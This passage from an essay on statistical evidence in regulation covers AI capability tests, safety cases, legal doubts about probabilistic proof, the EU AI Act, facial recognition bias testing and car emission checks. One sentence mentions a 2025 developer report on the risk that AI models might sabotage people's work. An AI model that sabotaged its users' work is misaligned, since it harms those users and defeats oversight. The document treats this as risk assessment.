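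Test results are easiest to use in an argument that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model fails all 50 hacking tasks in a test, for example, its success rate on similar tasks is below 5.8% at 95% confidence. But users may find better prompts or give the model better tools, and the confidence level doesn't account for either. Developers also need a different kind of argument once their models acquire the ability.

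Developers usually state the conclusions of their safety arguments in words rather than numbers. In a 2025 pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible" and gave no confidence level for that conclusion. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but not with all the reasoning.

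Suppose AI companies agreed on a series of limits on their models' capabilities, and each company had to show adequate safeguards before passing the next limit. They might measure capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. This score might show when a model has reached a limit, but it doesn't measure how well the safeguards work. The companies would still need to agree on what counts as adequate and how sure they have to be that the safeguards meet that standard.

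### Assessors without a pass mark

The main objection to safety cases is that a persuasive argument can be wrong, and assessors have no pass mark to check it against. A statistical test has a known false approval rate if its assumptions hold, but nobody knows how often assessors accept a bad safety case.

Consumer groups and carmakers both raised this problem when the US road safety agency asked for comments on the UN draft. Consumer Reports (2026) warned that, without independent assessment, a safety case could become "a documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its cars are safe enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, complained that the comparison with a human driver "lacks objective measurement criteria". It also feared that companies would have to keep testing without knowing when they had done enough. It argued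 that outside reviewers wouldn't solve the problem because they too rely on personal judgement. The alliance still supported adopting the global regulation.

The British government has since found that some requirements in the binding version have no specific provisions for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a September 2026 paper.

A safety case can fail even with outside review. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An independent adviser had approved the aircraft's recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

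Other arguments have contained faulty reasoning too. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) based *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* partly on fallacies they had found in real safety arguments. The taxonomy helps reviewers recognise common mistakes, but doesn't measure how many a typical reviewer misses.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that a pass mark only helps if the test measures the right thing. The program that calls every mole harmless passes its test, but an assessor who asked how many melanomas it had found would reject it. Decades of Nimrod flights without such a fire would also have looked reassuring in a statistical test.

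This reply shows why regulators need arguments as well as tests, but not why they should drop pass marks. They can require both by making each sub-claim about a failure rate pass a statistical test and having assessors judge the remaining questions, such as whether pharmacists will keep checking carefully.

Regulators could also test the assessors by giving them safety cases with deliberate flaws. If an assessor finds 24 of 30 serious flaws, the measured miss rate is 20%, but at 95% confidence the true rate for flaws of that kind could be as high as 36%. The regulator might then assign a second assessor to each application, preferably one with different training, who would be less likely to miss the same flaws.

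## Statistics alone are not proof: the legal objection

Courts often refuse to decide a case on a probability alone, even one well above the level they normally require. If they are right to refuse, a regulator might also be wrong to approve an AI system on a test result alone, whatever the confidence level.

### The gatecrasher and the bus

In most civil cases, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than false. Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, applied this rule to an imaginary rodeo. The organisers count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 499 paid. They issued no tickets, and nobody can say who climbed over the fence. The probability that any one spectator didn't pay is 50.1%, so the organisers should win if they sue that person for the price of admission. They should also win against each of the other 999, and could collect 1,000 admission fees after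 admitting that 499 people had already paid.

This seems plainly unjust, even though a court that found all 1,000 spectators liable would be wrong 499 times, compared with 501 times if it found none of them liable.

Cohen blamed the idea that the two sides divide a fixed amount of merit, so that if the organisers have 50.1%, the spectator has 49.9%. He preferred to see a trial as a contest between two cases, each of which can be strong or weak regardless of the other.

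Raising the required probability doesn't remove the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes an example by Charles Nesson in which 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard. Nobody can tell which prisoner took no part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people would not convict one on that figure alone.

The best-known example is a real case, *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945). At about 1 a.m. on 6 February 1941, an oncoming bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced a woman to swerve into a parked car. She couldn't say whose bus it was, but Rapid Transit had the only franchise for a bus line on that street. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled for the company because a private or chartered bus could also have used the street. The judges required "actual belief" that the bus was the company's, and favourable "mathematical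 chances" were not enough.

The case itself involved no percentages; lawyers added them later. Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) made famous a version in which the defendant runs four-fifths of the blue buses in town. If that share were enough for a victim to win, the company would have to pay for every accident caused by an unidentified blue bus, even though it runs only some of them, and victims would have no reason to look for better evidence. Tribe was more willing to accept the figure from a victim who could explain why no better evidence existed.

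California's courts found a compromise in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), in which a woman couldn't tell which company had made the drug that harmed her. Each manufacturer could be liable for damages in proportion to its market share, so a company with four-fifths of the market would pay four-fifths of the damages.

### One chance in 12 million

In 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. A neighbour saw a white woman with a blond ponytail run to a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. The police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, who roughly matched this description. At their trial, the prosecutor asked a mathematics instructor to assume these probabilities:

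| Characteristic | Assumed probability |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blond hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplying these probabilities gives one in 12 million, which the prosecutor treated as the chance that the couple were innocent. The jury convicted them. Janet did not appeal, but Malcolm did, and the Supreme Court of California reversed his conviction in *People v. Collins* (1968).

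The prosecutor had no evidence for any of the six figures. Multiplying them is also valid only if the characteristics are independent, but many men with beards have moustaches. If all bearded men did, correcting this mistake alone would change the result to one in 3 million.

Even a correct figure would have been the chance that a random couple fit the description, not the chance that the defendants were innocent. The Supreme Court of California assumed that about 12 million couples could have been in the area and that each had a one in 12 million chance of fitting the description. If one couple fit it, the probability that at least one other couple did too was over 40%. People make a similar mistake when they read a 5% false approval rate as a 5% chance that an approved program is unacceptable.

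The judges saw "no inherent incompatibility" between law and mathematics, and the same court has since accepted DNA statistics. In *People v. Soto* (1999), it recalled approving a method that takes a range of scientifically supported match probabilities and uses those most favourable to the accused. In 2008 it accepted the multiplication of DNA probabilities in a murder case, according to Prison Legal News' *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA "Match" Statistics*. Scientists generally accepted the method by then, whereas the prosecutor in *Collins* had made up the numbers.

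### Tribe's case against numbers at trial

Tribe thought even correct mathematics could damage a trial. He was replying to Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley, who wanted experts to show jurors how to update their beliefs with Bayes' theorem. In their example, a murderer has left a palm print on a knife. It resembles the print of the victim's boyfriend, and only one person in a thousand has a print like it. A juror who initially thought the boyfriend was 25% likely to be the killer should now put the probability at 99.7%.

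That calculation assumes the killer was certain to leave a matching print and that an innocent man's print could match only by coincidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a guilty boyfriend would have left no matching print, perhaps because he wore gloves, and a 10% chance that someone would have framed an innocent one. The probability that he is the killer then falls to 75%. Tribe feared that jurors would remember an impressive number and forget the possibilities that are hard to measure. Regulators who rely on a confidence level risk making the same mistake.

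His other objections concern the purpose of a trial. He argued that jurors who must put a number on their suspicions before hearing the defence can no longer presume the accused innocent. If they convict at a 95% probability of guilt, they announce that they accept a one in 20 risk of punishing an innocent person. Tribe acknowledged that any system will convict some innocent people, but saw a moral difference between tolerating such mistakes and telling jurors to aim for a set rate of them. He also wanted the public to be able to understand verdicts, although he allowed that accuracy might matter more in highly technical disputes.

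### What the percentages leave out

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggested that the missing element is a causal link between the evidence and the event. Suppose an unidentified cab causes an accident in a town where Red Cab runs six of every ten cabs and Green Cab runs the rest. Red Cab's share of the cabs neither explains the accident nor is explained by it. A witness's report that the cab looked red would supply a causal link, because the cab's being red would explain what the witness saw. Evidence that Red Cab's drivers got drunk at a company party that evening would also count, because their drinking could explain the accident.

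Thomson did not claim that such evidence is always more reliable than a percentage, since eyewitnesses are often wrong. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, her concern was that a correct verdict shouldn't be "just luck". She did not object to all statistics. For example, if an employer's workforce has a very different racial mix from the local population, a policy of discrimination could explain both that difference and the employer's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

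In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test, which is whether the evidence is sensitive, meaning that it would probably have been different had the claim been false. A reliable witness's statement that the cab was red is sensitive, because the witness would probably have said something else if the cab had been green. Red Cab's 60% share of the cabs is not, because it would have been the same if a green cab had caused the accident.

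They think courts should care about this mainly because of its effect on behaviour. At the rodeo, a spectator who pays is as likely to lose in court as one who climbs the fence, so a court that relies on the count gives nobody a reason to pay. This explanation works less well for the buses. A company that must pay for every accident involving an unidentified bus still saves money each time its drivers avoid one. Its smaller competitor has less reason to be careful, because it never pays for such accidents.

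Martin Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018) looks at what would need explaining if a claim were false despite the evidence for it. If a witness reports a red cab and the cab was green, something must have gone wrong, such as bad lighting or a lie. If a company runs 80% of the buses and one of the other buses caused the accident, nothing needs explaining, because that should happen in one accident out of five.

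These accounts can lead to different conclusions about real cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith treats a DNA match from a database search alone like the percentages in the imaginary cases, while Enoch and colleagues do not. Some American appeal courts have allowed convictions based on such a match alone. Anyone who thinks the match is not enough has to explain why a juror should trust an eyewitness more than a match that would occur by chance once in many millions.

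### Defending decisions based on probability

Some defenders of probability would give up the intuition instead, arguing that people trust witnesses too much and that statistics could make verdicts more accurate. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) take a more moderate view in criticizing an English Court of Appeal decision. They argue that the laws of probability help courts avoid contradictions, without claiming that Bayesian calculations are necessary or sufficient for finding the facts.

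Edward Cheng proposed in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (2012) that courts compare rival explanations of the evidence rather than ask whether one claim is more than 50% likely. Under this test, if the blue bus company's share of the traffic would be 80% whichever company's bus hit the victim, that figure doesn't favour either explanation, and the victim loses. Christian Dahlman replied that under plausible assumptions the figure does favour one side, because a company with more buses on the road is more likely to have one in an accident.

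Cheng's approach also helps with claims that have several parts. Suppose a victim must prove that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused an injury. The two are independent, and each is 70% likely. The probability of both is only 49%, so the victim would lose under a 50% rule despite having proved each part. Cheng would compare this 49% with each alternative separately: 21% for carelessness without causation, 21% for causation without carelessness, and 9% for neither. The victim would win because their explanation is the most probable of the four, even though the three alternatives add up to 51%.

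Louis Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) sets the standard of proof by its effect on what people do before any trial. If courts require less evidence, they deter more harmful acts, but they also discourage harmless ones, because innocent people are more likely to have to pay. The best standard depends on the size of these effects, and there is no reason to expect it to match a 50% probability in every kind of case. This reply explains much of what is puzzling about the 50% threshold, but a court would need to know a lot about behaviour to replace that threshold.

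### Does the objection apply to product approval?

Tribe made an exception for legal questions that are themselves statistical, such as a company's market share, a victim's expected lifetime earnings or whether officials chose a jury at random. Whether a program fails on fewer than 1% of uses is the same kind of question. Apart from this exception, the reasoning from here on extends these theories to product approval, and the people who proposed them might not accept it.

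The rodeo count is excellent evidence of how many people got in without paying, even though it is poor evidence against any one spectator. Approval likewise concerns all the prescriptions a program will handle. The regulator doesn't have to conclude anything about a particular prescription, so it avoids the inference from a group to an individual case that causes the trouble in court.

A test on random prescriptions also has the causal link Thomson looks for, because the program itself makes the mistakes the testers count. The result is sensitive too, because an unacceptable program would probably have failed. The false approval rate in effect measures this sensitivity. The bus company's market share is not sensitive, because it would be the same even if the company were innocent.

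Comparing rival explanations, as Cheng recommends, also favours the test. In the 2,000-case test, a program that fails on 0.5% of uses is about 21 times as likely to pass as one that fails on 1%. But his method for claims with several parts would be too lenient for a safety case. If the case depends on ten independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true, there is only a 60% chance that all ten are true. That outcome may be far more probable than any other single combination of true and false claims, but patients could be at risk in all the other combinations.

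Smith's theory is harder to satisfy. A bad program may pass simply because its sample contained unusually few of the prescriptions it gets wrong, and its passing would need no further explanation. A regulator that applied his condition strictly could therefore never rely on a random sample. Regulators have less reason to apply the condition than criminal courts do, because neither approving nor refusing a program condemns anyone, and after a refusal the company can improve the program or test more cases.

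Patients could still object that the regulator has knowingly accepted a risk on their behalf, much as Tribe objected to jurors who convict at 95%. But a regulator writes a rule for hundreds of products, which makes it more like the designers of a court system than a jury with one defendant. Leaving the false approval rate unstated would make it harder for patients to challenge, without reducing it.

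Kaplow's argument gives the regulator another reason to think about that rate, because a higher one could attract more companies with unacceptable programs. Suppose 300 such companies apply under a 5% false approval rate, and 15 of their programs pass. If a 10% rate attracted another 300 such companies, 60 of the 600 programs would pass, four times as many as before.

### Relying on similar products

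The objection is stronger when a company relies on how other products have performed. If 95% of earlier prescription readers were acceptable, the company might argue that its own is 95% likely to be acceptable. This is the rodeo argument, used in the applicant's favour. The figure would be the same even if the company's program were terrible, so a careless company could benefit from the work of more careful competitors.

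The choice of comparison is also arbitrary. Perhaps 95% of prescription readers are acceptable, but only 60% of this company's products are. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who smokes and exercises regularly. If 3% of smokers and 0.1% of regular exercisers have lung cancer, neither figure gives that person's risk.

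This is a problem for the decision theorists' proposal to adjust the pass mark to the share of bad applicants, because a program's approval would then depend partly on other companies' products. If that share is so small that the rule approves even programs that fail the test, the regulator is very close to deciding by market share.

A regulator can still consider some evidence about other products. Evidence about an earlier version of the same program can be relevant if the two versions share a model and the update changed little, because the shared model would help explain how both perform. The company should have to show this connection, and should still test the new version.

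### Using an approved system against one person

Approval also gives an official little guidance on whether to act on a particular result. Suppose a government uses AI to look for fraud in 100,000 benefit claims. The system finds 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

| | 5% of claims are fraudulent | 1% of claims are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 4,500 | 900 |
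| Honest claims flagged | 950 | 990 |
| Share of flagged claims that are honest | 17% | 52% |
| Share of all claims the system gets wrong | 1.5% | 1.1% |

The system would meet a 2% limit on its failure rate whether 5% or 1% of claims are fraudulent. At 5%, a flagged person is about 83% likely to have committed fraud, close to the figure for the blue buses. At 1%, most flagged people are honest. An official who stops every flagged payment would be judging these people on statistics alone, like the spectators at the rodeo.

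It also matters why the system flagged someone. If it found wages in the tax records of a person who claimed to have no job, the person's own conduct could explain the flag. If it relied on age and neighbourhood, it might have flagged the same person whether or not they were honest. A test of the overall failure rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Searches for suspects have the problem that the court identified in *Collins*. If a face recognition system wrongly matches one innocent person in 10,000, the police should expect about 20 false matches from a search of 200,000 photographs. Such a system could be accurate enough for approval and still give the police very weak evidence against any one person it matches.

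A regulator can take account of this by limiting the use it approves. It could allow the fraud system to choose which claims an official investigates, but not to stop anyone's payments. The official would then need evidence about the person, such as a payslip, before taking money away.

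## Who must prove what, and how firmly

The starting assumption of a hypothesis test determines who bears the burden of proof, because it decides the outcome when the evidence is thin. In the pharmacy example, the regulator assumes the program is unacceptable, so the company has to produce the evidence. The regulator could instead assume the program is acceptable and refuse it only after more failures than a program at the 1% limit would plausibly produce.

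Both tests could be labeled "95% confidence", because each has at most a 5% chance of rejecting its starting assumption when that assumption is true. The last column of the table is for a program that fails on 3% of uses, three times the limit.

| Cases tested | Passes if the regulator assumes "unacceptable" | Passes if the regulator assumes "acceptable" | Chance that the 3% program passes the second test |
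|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Never | Up to 1 failure | 88% |
| 100 | Never | Up to 3 failures | 65% |
| 299 | No failures | Up to 6 failures | 21% |
| 2,000 | Up to 12 failures | Up to 28 failures | Under 0.1% |

Under the second test, a company with a bad program has an incentive to test as little as it can. With 2,000 cases, the two tests agree on any program that fails 12 times or fewer, or 29 times or more. Between 13 and 28 failures, the evidence is too weak to reject either assumption, so whether the program passes depends on which assumption the regulator started with.

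Raising the confidence level widens this gap. At 99% confidence, the first test allows 9 failures and the second allows 31. A high confidence level therefore protects the public only if the company has to prove safety, and protects the company if the regulator has to prove danger.

### The 95% rule for proving harm

Researchers usually start by assuming that a substance has no effect, and reject that assumption only when their results would be very unlikely if it were true. In *Regulating Toxic Substances* (1993), the philosopher Carl Cranor argued that courts and agencies that adopt this rule end up protecting the makers of dangerous products, because many studies are too small to detect real harm.

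Suppose one worker in 1,000 normally develops leukaemia over a certain period, and a solvent doubles that risk. In a study of 2,000 exposed workers, researchers would expect four cases instead of two, but they would need six to reject "no harm" at the 5% level, so they would miss the danger 79% of the time. If they accepted a 15% chance of a false alarm, they would need only four cases and would miss the danger 43% of the time.

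In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued on moral grounds that when regulators can't avoid both errors, they should restrict a harmless product rather than permit a harmful one. Producers profit from the product and usually know most about it, while the people exposed to it often haven't agreed to the risk and may never receive compensation.

One reply is that false alarms do harm too. If an agency studied 1,000 harmless substances, moving from a 5% rule to a 15% rule could raise false alarms from 50 to 150, and some of the substances used as replacements might be worse. A larger study also helps more than a looser rule. With 10,000 workers, researchers using the ordinary 5% rule would miss the doubled risk only 16% of the time. But workers keep breathing the solvent during a larger study, so the reply is strongest when the data already exist.

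Cranor objects to rules that make the public prove harm. This objection supports a strict test before sale, when the company has to prove safety, but it counts against a strict test when an authority wants to remove a product already on the market.

### What courts have required of regulators

The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered yearly cuts in the lead content of petrol under a law covering fuel additives that "will endanger" public health, and manufacturers challenged the order. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the agency could assess the risk and, if it was significant, act before the harm happened. The majority noted that scientists typically want a probability of error below 5%, while ordinary civil cases require only 51% certainty, and refused to hold the agency to the scientists' standard.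 The majority made the common mistake of treating a 5% error rate as 95% certainty that a claim is true, but the ruling doesn't depend on that mistake.

The Supreme Court was stricter four years later. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, under a policy of assuming that no level of a cancer-causing substance is safe unless industry proved otherwise. In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the justices struck down the new limit because OSHA had not first shown that a lower limit was necessary. Three of them added that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million presents a significant risk.

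Their opinion, by Justice John Paul Stevens, separates the size of a risk from the strength of the evidence for it. Stevens thought a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes significant. OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, and could use cautious assumptions to do so. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that this left workers to bear the medical uncertainty. OSHA brought back the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, this time with an estimate of the risk.

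European judges gave regulators more discretion in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002). The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, for fear that resistant bacteria would spread to people. *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary in the *German Law Journal*, notes that Pfizer was the drug's only producer in the world. The Court of First Instance upheld the ban, although the EU's own scientific committee had not supported it. The court held that authorities could act before they had conclusive evidence of a risk, but that they needed a scientific assessment and not just conjecture.

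In 2011 the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that a company may have to tell investors about reports of harm even if they are not statistically significant. Matrixx, which made the cold remedy Zicam, had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell, but these were too few or too patchy for statistical analysis. When the news came out in February 2004, its shares fell from $13.05 to $9.94 in a day, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Determines Materiality Standard Adverse Event Reports*. Matrixx argued that companies should have to disclose such reports only once they were statistically significant, because investors would otherwise be overwhelmed by unreliable information. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* explains that doctors, regulators and courts often act on other evidence of causation, and the justices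 thought reasonable investors might too.

Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* argues for reading the court's remarks on causation narrowly. That seems right, because a report can matter to investors without proving that the product caused the harm. Reports about AI systems have the same limits. If 12 pharmacists report wrong doses from an AI program that reads prescriptions, we can't calculate its failure rate without knowing how many prescriptions it has read, but the reports are still a good reason to investigate it.

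### Before and after sale under the AI Act

The EU AI Act puts the burden of proof on the provider, which must document compliance and sign a declaration that the system conforms before selling it. Article 16 also requires the provider to demonstrate conformity whenever a national authority makes a reasoned request. Under internal control, though, the provider assesses its own system and doesn't need outside approval before sale.

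Once a system is on the market, the authority has to act first. Under Article 79, it evaluates a system if it has "sufficient reason" to think the system presents a risk, and it can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. If the provider followed a harmonised standard, the authority must also rebut the presumption of conformity.

Suppose an authority tests a prescription-reading program that is already on the market and counts 25 failures in 2,000 cases, a rate of 1.25%. A regulator using the 95% test before sale would have refused the program on this result. But a program that exactly meets the 1% limit would fail at least 25 times in about 16% of such tests, so the authority can't show at 95% confidence that this one exceeds the limit. The Act doesn't state how sure an authority must be, and a court might accept less. If the court required 95% confidence,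 this result wouldn't be enough to remove the program from the market.

Some rules in the Act lower this barrier. Article 82 lets authorities act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. Under Article 73, providers must report a serious incident once they establish that their system caused it, or that there is a "reasonable likelihood" that it did. As in the Zicam case, they can't wait for statistical significance to report.

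Under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, a court presumes that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. The manufacturer then has to rebut that presumption.

### Police face recognition and the missing evidence of bias

People who test for discrimination often get the burden of proof backwards. They assume that a system treats two groups equally, and if they find no statistically significant difference, they conclude that it does. A small test will nearly always lead to that conclusion.

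South Wales Police made a simpler version of this mistake. They used cameras to compare faces in crowds with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, whom the cameras had probably scanned twice, took them to court. He argued, among other things, that they had neglected their legal duty to consider whether the software might discriminate by race or sex. The first court rejected this argument because nobody had produced firm evidence of bias. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal said this "put the cart before the horse", because the duty exists so that authorities don't overlook such information.

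The police had offered an officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. He found that 98.5% of the false alerts and 98% of the correct ones involved people he classed as "white north European", and concluded that he had seen no bias. But the police had deleted the data on everyone who walked past without causing an alert, so they didn't know how many people of each race the cameras had scanned.

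The false alert figures are almost useless without the racial makeup of the people scanned. About 205 of the false alerts involved White people and three involved others. Suppose the cameras scanned 100,000 faces. If 99.5% of them were White, the false alert rate was 0.2% for White people and 0.6% for everyone else, nearly three times as high. If 95% were White, the rate for everyone else was less than a third of the rate for White people.

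The manufacturer said it had trained the software on a wide range of faces but would not release the details, for commercial reasons. The Court of Appeal found that understandable, but held that the police could not delegate their duty to a supplier. It also held that having an officer check each match was not enough, because people also misidentify faces. The judges did not find that the software was biased. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, present the case as a question of whether the government or the affected person should test for discrimination and prove it. The ruling required the police to test for discrimination, but not to prove that the software was fair.

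### How a seven-point gap became "equitable"

The police then commissioned proper tests. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, sent 405 extras and police cadets through the crowds at five police operations (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). It later ran the video through a newer version of the same company's software, with a list of about 178,000 faces. The laboratory counted the system as equitable if any difference between groups was "not statistically significant".

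At the default setting, the software recognised Black women on 83% of their walks past the cameras and everyone else on 90%. The p-value was 0.051, which means a gap at least this large would appear in 5.1% of tests if the software treated both groups equally. This was above the 5% cut-off, so the system passed. With only 60 Black women in the test, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about zero to 14 percentage points.

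The result doesn't prove discrimination either. Testers who compare six groups will often find that one does badly by chance, and Mansfield did not correct for this. The test was inconclusive, which counted as a pass under the rule.

False matches were rarer. At the default setting, the software matched seven people to a stranger on the list, four of them Asian, three Black and none White. Mansfield found no significant imbalance here, but that finding can depend on which statistical test the laboratory runs, and a simple calculation suggests there was one. White people made up 45% of those tested, so if race made no difference, the chance that none of the seven would be White is about 1.5%. All seven were also aged 21 to 30, as were about a quarter of those tested. If age made no difference, seven people would all fall into the same one of the four age groups about once in 4,000 tests.

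Mansfield's report sensibly recommended that police use the default setting or a stricter one, because at a looser setting the software falsely matched 22 Black people, 8 Asian people and 3 White people. With an ordinary watchlist of 10,000 faces, the default would give a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000.

Others claimed more than the data supported. A police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, said there were settings with "no statistical significance between demographic performance". ID Tech Wire's *Does LFR Have a Racial Bias?* said that "bias was eliminated from the system".

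### Later tests in Britain

Two years later, the laboratory tested the software that British police use to search the Police National Database for a face from a photograph. It used the same volunteers' pictures. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the share of searches that returned a false match when the person was not in the database:

| Group | Setting 0.80 | Setting 0.85 | Setting 0.90 |
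|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black women was about 250 times the rate for White people, a difference that was obvious without a sensitive statistical test. At 0.85 the pattern was the same, but the laboratory considered the differences too small to call statistically significant. At 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but the software missed 13% of the Black people who were in the database, compared with 9% of the White people and 2% of the Asian people.

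Nobody had told the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays *The Guardian*'s coverage. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, not evidence.

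The laboratory's rule still allows software to count as fair on little evidence. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a test in which one setting produced seven false alerts, involving an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. The laboratory called this number "too low to reveal demographic variation" and then considered the software equitable at that setting. One of the 60 Black women in the test had false alerts. With the very large watchlist the laboratory used, the true share of Black women who would have them could be as high as one in 13, at 95% confidence.

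The same report also contains a better rule, which accepts a statistically significant difference only if it hardly matters to the people affected. The rule checks whether the worst-off group stays below one false alert per 1,000 people, a figure from police guidance. The software failed this check at a looser setting with 18,000 faces on the watchlist, where Black women would have had about one false alert per 375. The laboratory could strengthen the rule by applying it at every setting and comparing the limit with each group's upper confidence bound, though small groups would then need many more volunteers.

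### Testing for equality instead of difference

A company or police force that claims equal treatment should have to prove it. Statisticians do this with an equivalence test, which reverses the starting assumption:

1. Before the test, someone sets a margin, the largest gap between the groups that would be acceptable.
2. The tester assumes that the true gap is at least as large as the margin, in one direction or the other.
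3. The tester measures the gap $d$ and its standard error $SE$, and calculates the interval $d \pm 1.645 \times SE$.
4. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the tester rejects the assumption and can claim that the groups are equivalent.

A 90% confidence interval limits the chance of wrongly claiming equivalence to about 5%, because the true gap can lie beyond only one end of the margin.

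Suppose a system recognises 89% of men and 87% of women, and the margin is five percentage points. The table shows what happens with 200 and with 2,500 people in each group. It also includes the gap between Black women and everyone else in the 2023 test.

| Test | Measured gap | p-value for a difference | 90% interval for the gap | Equivalent within five points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people per group | 2 points | 0.54 | −3.3 to 7.3 | Not shown |
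| 2,500 people per group | 2 points | 0.03 | 0.5 to 3.5 | Yes |
| Police test, 2023 | 7 points | 0.051 | 1 to 13 | Not shown |

Under the laboratory's 2023 rule, the system would have passed on the small test and could have failed on the large one, although the large test is much better evidence that the gap is small. Under an equivalence test, more data help an applicant whose system has only a small gap. If the system really recognised 88% of both groups, testing about 725 people from each would give it an 80% chance of passing.

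Someone still has to choose the margin, and one that is too wide can hide a serious problem. With a margin of ten percentage points, the Police National Database software would count as treating Black and White people equivalently at the 0.80 setting, even though its false match rate was more than 100 times higher for Black people. For rare errors, a regulator should limit the ratio between the groups' error rates, or each group's own rate.

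### The four-fifths ratio and New York's audits

American employers have long used a cruder comparison. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a group's selection rate is generally evidence of discrimination if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

The ratio alone doesn't account for chance. If a tool selects men and women with the same 35% probability and 50 of each apply, one group's selection rate will still fall below four-fifths of the other's about 40% of the time. Conversely, an employer that selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.84, although the difference is almost certainly real. The guidelines warn about small numbers and let smaller differences count if they are both statistically and practically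 significant, but people who quote the rule often leave this out.

Since July 2023, New York City employers that screen candidates with an automated tool have had to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. For each group, the auditor divides its selection rate by the highest group's rate. The city sets no minimum for this ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.5 can stay in use. It also doesn't require a confidence interval, even for a ratio of 1.0 based on a handful of applicants. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

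The employer therefore has to measure and publish, but doesn't have to prove that its tool is fair. A rejected candidate who sues can use the ratio as evidence if the employer has published one. Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it.

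## Where regulators already decide by statistical test

Regulators have written statistical tests into the rules for cars, medical tests and packaged food. They routinely use these statistical tests to decide approvals, but many require less certainty than a 95% confidence level.

### Car emissions: both error rates in the rules

UN Regulation 83 limits pollution from new cars. After approving a model, an authority can test cars taken at random from the production line to check that they still meet the limits. The version on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library, states two error rates for this check. If 40% of the cars exceed the limits, production should pass 95% of the time, so the producer's risk is 5%. If 65% exceed them, production should pass only 10% of the time, which is the consumer's risk.

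The authority starts with three cars and adds one at a time until it reaches a decision, up to a maximum of 32. For each pollutant, it calculates a score:

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\ln(\text{limit}) - \ln(\text{emissions of car } i)}{s}$$

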